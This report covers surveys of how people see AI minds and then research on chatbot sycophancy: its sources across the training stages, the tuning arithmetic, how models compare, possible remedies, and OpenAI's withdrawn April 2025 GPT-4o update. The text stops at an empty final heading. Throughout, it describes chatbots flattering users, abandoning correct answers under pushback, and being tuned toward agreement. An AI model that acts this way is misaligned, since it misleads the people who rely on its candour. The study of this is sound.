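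Human-like metaphors for AI have clearly become more common, but this does not prove that more people believe AI has a mind. The score measures how people phrase a comparison, and the phrasing can hide how they think AI works. One participant said that AI was like a professor because it always has the answer. This counts as human-like, but the person may think of AI as an enormous store of answers. Another, whom the researchers put in the search-engine group, described it as Google pretending to be a human.

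In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction and 3% named search engines. Survey answers about "AI" in general are therefore not all about chatbots.

### Do people think chatbots have minds?

Many people are open to the idea that chatbots are conscious. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most US participants attributed some possibility of phenomenal consciousness to LLMs. But that majority would include anyone who thought it possible but very unlikely. The same review cites work by Ladak and Caviola showing that people attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

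It is also unclear what people mean when they say that a chatbot is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites research on expressive responding, in which people give survey answers to show an attitude rather than to report what they literally believe. A standard example is answers about the size of the crowd at a presidential inauguration. Similarly, someone might call a chatbot conscious to express fondness for it.

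Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, because they asked about many specific abilities and tried to change the answers. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in one part, which followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behavior. The first video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

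All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive (such as remembering things), emotional (such as having intentions) and physiological (such as feeling tired). The average rating across all participants was 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones. So participants thought LLMs could know and reason somewhat, but mostly rejected the idea that they feel or want anything.

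The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. It did not affect ratings of physiological capacities. The increases remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were generalizing beyond what they had heard. The average for emotional capacities was still near the bottom of the scale, so the video weakened viewers' doubts that LLMs have an inner life but did not remove them.

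Compared with watching no video, watching the machine or tool video did not reliably change the mental capacities that people attributed to LLMs, so explaining the mechanism did not make people see less of a mind. But both groups felt more confident than the no-video group that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted, and the machine group felt more positive about LLMs overall. People who watched the tool video trusted LLM output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings.

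In August 2025, the month of the Searchlight poll, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 in the first study to 5.22, while ratings of emotional capacities had hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. Cheng and colleagues also found people rating AI's abilities somewhat lower over time, but their data ended a year earlier and showed metaphors becoming more human-like, so the two studies do not show a single steady trend.

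Participants in the second study also answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that diving there was possible and then that it was completely banned. Some participants used Theta before rating the capacities. This lowered the cognitive ratings from 5.83 to 5.41 among those who had seen the companion video, which had strengthened belief in cognitive capacities, and from 5.33 to 4.79 among those who had seen the tool video.

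The videos made little difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. The companion video therefore changed beliefs about LLMs without making people rely on them more. People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. The drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. Explaining how LLMs work may therefore make people more alert to contradictions, even if it does not change what kind of mind they think an LLM has. But participants watched only one video, just before answering low-stakes questions, and Theta contradicted itself far more often than a commercial chatbot would.

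Real messages about companionship are more varied, and people may see them for months. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 20% of 2,002 British adults surveyed in December 2025 had used an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a character or a friend. The national figure is probably lower, since 93% of this online panel had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey. Of those who used LLMs at least weekly, 31% had used them for personal or emotional support. These people get the companion message from the chatbot itself, in conversations about their own lives.

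## What makes chatbots agree with their users?

A chatbot may tell a man he was right to cancel on his friend for the third time. This tendency to agree could come from pretraining, from later training on example answers and ratings, or from the system prompt and stored notes about him. Commercial chatbots go through these stages, which OpenAI described after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

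Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell which training stage caused a given behavior. The best evidence comes from a few smaller models, such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each stage. Researchers call the checkpoint at the end of pretraining a base model.

### Agreement learned from ordinary text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next in a text, and people who talk to each other online often share opinions. Suppose someone writes a message praising recent research in a field and then asks whether that research is on the wrong track. The most likely reply comes from someone who shares the writer's view. A model that predicts text well may therefore agree with a user without ever being rewarded for agreeing.

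In 2022, Perez and colleagues measured how often models chose the answer that matched a user's opinions. In each test message, an imaginary person described their background and opinions, then asked a question with two possible answers. Large base models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency, according to the account in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found the tendency in large base models, and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made it stronger. But the same year, a researcher who publishes as nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

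Yao and colleagues think researchers kept disagreeing partly because they were measuring two different behaviors. The team gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints of openly available models. Sometimes they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and sometimes they objected after the model answered. They also varied who made the claim, from a professor in the subject to a stranger who is nearly always wrong.

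They measured a claim's effect by how much it reduced the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to that of the answer the user suggested. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%, a lead of ln(0.60/0.20), or about 1.10. If the user's claim changes these to 45% and 35%, the lead falls to about 0.25. The model still gives its original answer, so a study that counted only changed answers would record no effect, even though the claim removed most of the lead.

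By this measure, every base model moved toward a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from the unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of speakers. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons between suggestions across their models and four sets of questions, and the released model matched its base model in 196 of 200 cases. However, part of the effect isn't deference, because merely putting a letter in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce that letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

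When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept a correct answer. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They did even worse when the user named another answer. Models that had gone through later training followed a wrong suggestion on 12–52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came in reply to their answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to pushback comes from later training.

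The second half of that conclusion is still disputed. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models from early pretraining to release. They used short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and then had the user disagree. They compared the effect with that of a neutral remark, because models sometimes drop a verdict even without pressure.

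Most of the 30 models began giving in to users before instruction tuning or preference tuning, at a point that depended on the training text. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B was 24 percentage points more likely to abandon its verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. Its developers then added text containing instructions and answers, and after 2,000 more training steps the gap was 59 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in from its first published checkpoint. The gap for Apertus 8B varied between 8 and 26 points during pretraining, with no steady trend. It was 10 points at the end of pretraining, and instruction tuning raised it to 27.

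Several differences could explain why Yao and colleagues found so little of this in base models. A model may give up a verdict more easily if somebody else wrote it. Huang and Cai's main test also had the user state the opposite verdict, whereas Yao and colleagues' base models held out best when the user objected without naming an alternative. The base version of Llama 3.1 changed its answer on about half of the questions when the user did name one. Finally, developers now mix conversations and instructions into pretraining, so it is no longer clearly separate from training a model to be an assistant. The finding that base models lean towards a claim in the prompt is fairly secure. Whether they also give in during a conversation depends on the model and the test.

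### What the example answers teach

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three models at each stage. In the factual test, a model answers mathematical and medical questions and then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The opinion test is the one from 2022, on which a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The advice test uses personal questions, including posts from "Am I the Asshole?", and scores how often a reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. All scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

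| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
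| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Before preference tuning, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it did afterwards. The advice scores, which are closest to the case of the man and his friend, rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of instruction tuning, then hardly changed. The base models' factual scores are harder to interpret because these models often produce garbled replies in conversation.

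Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity while it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers to the same question, and used the average difference to define a direction in that activity. Shifting the activity in this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic on 20 test prompts, but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. Instruction data and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples.

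This is weaker evidence than the scores, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The highest-scoring datasets were full of personas and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Other AI models that had already been through preference tuning also wrote much of the instruction data, so a habit that began with people's ratings could reach a new model through its example answers.

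### How tuning enlarges a slight preference

Preference tuning starts with comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, *r*. The standard formula for turning scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

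Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The further *a*'s score is above *b*'s, the closer *a*'s chance of winning gets to 100%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula's probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Developers then tune the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. In the ideal case, the result is

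new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the probabilities shrink or grow by the same factor so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger tuning.

The numbers in this example are invented. The chatbot has two possible replies to the man who canceled, one that agrees with him and one that is candid. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which implies a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The untuned model agrees 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

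- With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.20/0.5), about 1.5. They rise to 0.64, and the model agrees about 39% of the time.
- With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.20/0.1), about 7.4. They rise to 3.2, and the model agrees about 76% of the time.

The raters chose the candid reply in 45% of comparisons, but the strongly tuned model gives it only about a quarter of the time. Tuning can also reduce sycophancy. By the same arithmetic, if raters had preferred the candid reply 55% of the time, tuning with β = 0.1 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

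Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger tuning.) Tuning makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the exponential weight in the formula among the untuned model's replies. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, a few agreeing replies with unusually high scores can make agreement more common under strong tuning, even if agreeing replies score worse on average. How often the tuned model agrees also depends on how often the untuned model did. If the untuned model in the example had agreed only 1% of the time, the stronger tuning would have raised that to just 7%.

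### Do raters prefer agreement?

The argument depends on raters, or reward models, favoring agreement when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from paid raters. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but so was truthfulness in some form. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example is plausible.

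"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also tended to favor the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

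Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a correct claim is appropriate. They had a language model grade replies from three collections of human ratings on how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's ratings, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In all three collections, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

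When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. This might be because, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, people who rate answers to their own questions share the misconceptions in those questions, so they reward agreement more than independent raters do. But the two collections also differ in their raters, instructions and topics, and nobody has yet tested the conjecture by changing only who does the rating.

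A reward model may still learn to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user stated a false belief, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then drew several replies from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, which mimics tuning. Drawing more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

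Companies now often replace some human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, which can also make chatbots more likely to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write such criteria for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. On a test of how often a model agreed when it should not have, the models tuned for the values averaged 39.9% and those tuned against them 36.9%. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000, and was still growing. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values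 chosen at random moved sycophancy in both directions.

### Does preference tuning increase sycophancy in practice?

Preference tuning often does not make a model more sycophantic. In the table above, it raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and left it the same or lower in the other five. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results in 2023. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but other kinds of sycophancy did not increase. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

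But preference tuning can make a model much more likely to give in to its users, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference tuning.

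OLMo 3's preference tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without building a separate reward model. The same formula applies in reverse, giving an implied reward of β × ln(new probability / old probability). For much of the data, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, expecting the tuned model to learn whatever made the large one better. The large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and the tuned model seems to have learned that difference too.

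Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping which model's replies were labeled as preferred. OLMo 3 gave in to users 35% of the time when tuned to prefer the large model's replies and 0.6% of the time when tuned to prefer the tiny model's. Across 15 versions tuned with different pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the tuned model gave in. A developer reading the training data would have seen no obvious sycophancy. Of roughly 260,000 training pairs, only 11 showed a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred reply was the better answer.

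In Yang and colleagues' factual test of the same OLMo 3 model, preference tuning raised the rate of giving in by only 3.3 points, which differences between the tests could explain. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in to these 60% of the time before preference tuning, so their test may have been too harsh to detect a growing weakness to mild objections. On Tülu 3, the studies by Yang, Blank and Yao and their colleagues all found that the official preference tuning made the model slightly less likely to give in. When Blank and colleagues retuned the same model on pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, it became more than twice as likely to give in.

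These experiments show that preference tuning can either cause or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the data favors. Researchers still disagree about how much of the sycophancy in commercial chatbots comes from this stage. The three models in Yang and colleagues' study are small, and nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the largest ones.

Preference tuning can also have effects that average scores don't show. Huang and Cai found that later training moved a model's overall tendency to give in by a median of only 11 points, up or down, but largely decided which questions it gave in on. When they predicted where the released Tülu 3 8B would be weakest, using the checkpoint from its own preference tuning removed 85% of the error left after accounting for how the model behaved without pressure. Using another model built from the same base removed only 19%. Two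 chatbots with the same base model and the same average score may therefore fail different users.

### What the user and the company add

A company can still make a trained chatbot more agreeable with a system prompt. Memory can unintentionally have the same effect, because many products start each chat with a summary of what they have stored about the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such summaries on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from the chatbot, each in the voice of an invented person with a detailed history. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase seems to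 come from the match between the profile and the message.

Long conversations had smaller effects, which depended on their content. About 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. The same length of personal conversation raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different person. When 32,000 tokens of technical discussion followed a profile, the profile added 3.9 points instead of 7.0.

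The researchers scripted the earlier conversation, so the test can't show what happens when a chatbot's own flattery changes what the user says next. The profiles were also more complete and better organized than the information a real product may have stored. The test shows that memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is in everyday use.

### How sycophantic are current models?

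The same test is the most recent comparison of commercial models. With no profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the 14 models, which included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some Claude models had rates close to zero. The average rate was highest, at 34%, when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. The companies that make these models have since released newer ones.

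These rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy, because the researchers wrote every message to provoke it. An AI grader decided which agreement was inappropriate, though it matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The wide range of rates shows that chatbots don't have to be very sycophantic, and that a finding about one product may not hold for another. Someone who tried GPT-4o Mini and someone who tried a recent Claude model could reasonably form opposite theories about whether chatbots flatter people.

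It is harder to tell whether sycophancy is declining. In 2023, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when Sharma and colleagues challenged its answers, a far higher rate than any in the newer test. But it is easier to get a model to admit a mistake than to endorse a false claim, so the rates aren't comparable. Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models often gave in more than others in the same family.

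### Which remedies work?

Preference data can increase or reduce sycophancy, so changing that data is an obvious remedy, but the harmful part is hard to find. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a detection method linked to sycophancy, but this had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset. Swapping the labels worked, but it taught the model to prefer the replies of a much weaker model, which no developer would want. A more practical option is to collect replies from many models and have a judge choose between them. Pairs made this way produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

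Another remedy changes the reward instead of the data. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief, and calculated the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement. In the example above, that penalty is 0.20, the size of the reward gap, and the model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before tuning. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a penalty of this kind reduces sycophancy when software picks the best of several replies. The method requires detecting agreement automatically, which is difficult because people often imply their views without stating them. A strongly tuned model could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

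Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model chose fewer sycophantic replies when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, though it still did worse than a judge that always preferred the truth. When the standard reward model chose the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic. The figure would have been 25% with such a judge, because a model prompted to be sycophantic had written all the replies and sometimes none was truthful.

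Developers can also intervene after training. Yang and colleagues pushed their three models away from the sycophancy direction, which lowered scores on the 20 test prompts by 5 to 11 points out of 100, though only the drop for OLMo 3 was clearly larger than chance would explain. The effect of memory may be easier to reduce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving user profiles out of the prompt when a question calls for factual correction. This would cost a company little, but they did not test how well a product could recognize such questions.

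Making a model stubborn is a poor remedy for excessive agreement. Yao and colleagues found that later training increased a model's lead for its own answers two- to twentyfold, which protects wrong answers from correction as much as right ones from bad suggestions. A better model would keep a firm answer when the user merely objects, give more weight to a reliable source than an unreliable one, and yield more readily when it was unsure to begin with. None of the 13 checkpoints did all three, although each ability appeared in at least one.

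## Is the popular explanation of agreeable chatbots right?

Many people think that companies make chatbots agreeable on purpose to keep people using them, which is the engagement explanation. The rival training explanation is that agreeableness is largely a by-product of training. The two are compatible, since a company that wants more users may tune its chatbot on whatever users like and make it flattering without intending to.

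### What ChatGPT's users think

Kazi Noshin, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Sharifa Sultana collected users' own explanations of chatbot sycophancy in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community of 11.2 million members unaffiliated with OpenAI, for 73 words and phrases drawn from research on sycophancy. The search returned 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by some 54,000 people from July to December 2025.

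Some users blamed RLHF, reasoning that raters give higher marks to replies that affirm their views, so the model learns to affirm as a side effect. Others blamed the training data, reasoning that people like to please each other and the model learns from people. Many thought that OpenAI had made a business decision to keep users engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One of them compared it to the features that social networks use to hold people's attention, even to their detriment. Another pointed to the instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt to match the user's "vibe". Still others held users responsible. One argued that a chatbot will naturally become a yes-man for someone whose messages contradict each other, and another that everyone's chats together shape how ChatGPT talks.

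Researchers have confirmed parts of most of these theories. Even base models tend to favor a claim made in the prompt, as the training-data theory would predict, and raters in some datasets slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. The idea that users shape ChatGPT together is also partly right, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on feedback from its users, although the weights stay fixed while people chat.

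Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 0.05% of the discussion blamed RLHF, or about 70 posts and comments if that is a share of everything they collected. This is a poor guide to how popular the training explanation is, because they estimated by keyword and could miss people who described the mechanism in other words. Their search terms also included "press", "letter" and "political", which probably brought in many unrelated threads and lowered every percentage. They wrote that "many users" blamed a business decision but gave no figure, so the study can't establish which explanation is more common. Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more technical than the public. These users were writing after OpenAI had publicly explained an episode of flattery that spring, so some may have been repeating what they had read.

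### Whom people blame

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports on interviews that asked 34 people aged 18 to 29 who was responsible for manipulative chatbot replies. In one scenario, a user asked for an honest guess at their IQ and the chatbot put it at 130–140, which half of the participants considered manipulative. In another, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant gave the engagement explanation for this reply, saying the chatbot was just "echoing your view so you stay engaged".

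Participants blamed different parties in different scenarios. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot produced academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. When a chatbot flattered a user about their IQ, 6 blamed the user for being taken in. Participants who thought the behavior was deliberate tended to blame the company, which one said had "intentionally" made the model act this way. Those who suspected a "technical issue", as one put it, sometimes hesitated to blame anyone.

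These answers probably overstate how often young users suspect a motive. The interviewers began by asking whether a reply felt "manipulative or deceptive", which suggests that somebody is manipulating the user. If a participant saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the kind of manipulation in question. The researchers' written definition of flattery also mentions engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

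Outsiders can seldom check either explanation against what a company did. They can for one GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two accounts of the update, and the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

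OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update. The handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went on to A/B testing, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25.

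Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said that it had been trying to improve the chatbot's default personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, gave more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change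 had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI also said it released the update because its pre-release tests and A/B results looked good, though none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

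OpenAI's account and the newspaper's differ on whether anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The version that OpenAI restored also had the problem. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had trouble following these changes. One person in Noshin and colleagues' collection remembered the April release as objective and thought the flattery began after May.

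The engagement explanation combines four claims: that the company intends its chatbot to agree with users, that engagement data influence training or release decisions, that agreement makes people use the chatbot more, and that the company could stop the chatbot from being so agreeable. The April update is better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

### Does the company intend agreement?

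OpenAI's written policy was against flattery. Fortune reported at the time that the new personality broke the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which said the assistant was there to help users and "not flatter them". Nobody whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote describes an order to make ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the new personality is weaker evidence that it didn't want flattery, because a company that did would also have withdrawn a version that drew so much ridicule.

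But OpenAI did intend something close to agreement. Over several years, the Model Behavior team had changed ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to a warm, empathetic friend's. Warmth and agreement are hard to separate in training. *The Siren Song of LLMs* cites experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. The system prompt line that the Reddit user found, about matching the user's vibe, fits this pattern because a model that copies an angry user's manner may well take the user's side too.

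OpenAI also wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. On the evidence so far, the claim of intent is wrong if it means that OpenAI set out to produce flattery. It is closer to the truth if it means that the company wanted a friendlier chatbot, knew that friendliness could turn into flattery, and released a version that its own specialists had doubts about.

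In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The subscribers who asked for it back wanted its warmth, and they could have known about its flattery, which had been public knowledge since April.

### Do engagement data feed training or release decisions?

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on user feedback, but a thumbs-up measures approval, not how much someone uses the chatbot. The man who canceled on his friend might give a thumbs-up to a reply that took his side and then not open ChatGPT again for a week.

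Besides the buttons, ChatGPT collected this feedback by showing users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asking which they preferred, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, whose voters tended to favor replies that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

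None of these reports describes OpenAI directly rewarding a model for longer chats or return visits. But the training data did record what users liked, so the claim is half right about training.

The popular explanation is right about release decisions. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. HH did well on it. If engineers produce many versions and release the one that brings the most people back, they are optimizing for engagement even if it never enters the training formula. One round of selection among a handful of finalists may not change much, but OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness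 in a year.

The comparison with social media holds in part. A feed can rank posts for each person by what keeps that person coming back, whereas OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a model that it had tuned on many people's approval and then chosen partly because more users returned.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the measure, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People do return to useful things, but the return rate doesn't show whether someone came back for good advice or for praise.

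### Does agreement raise use?

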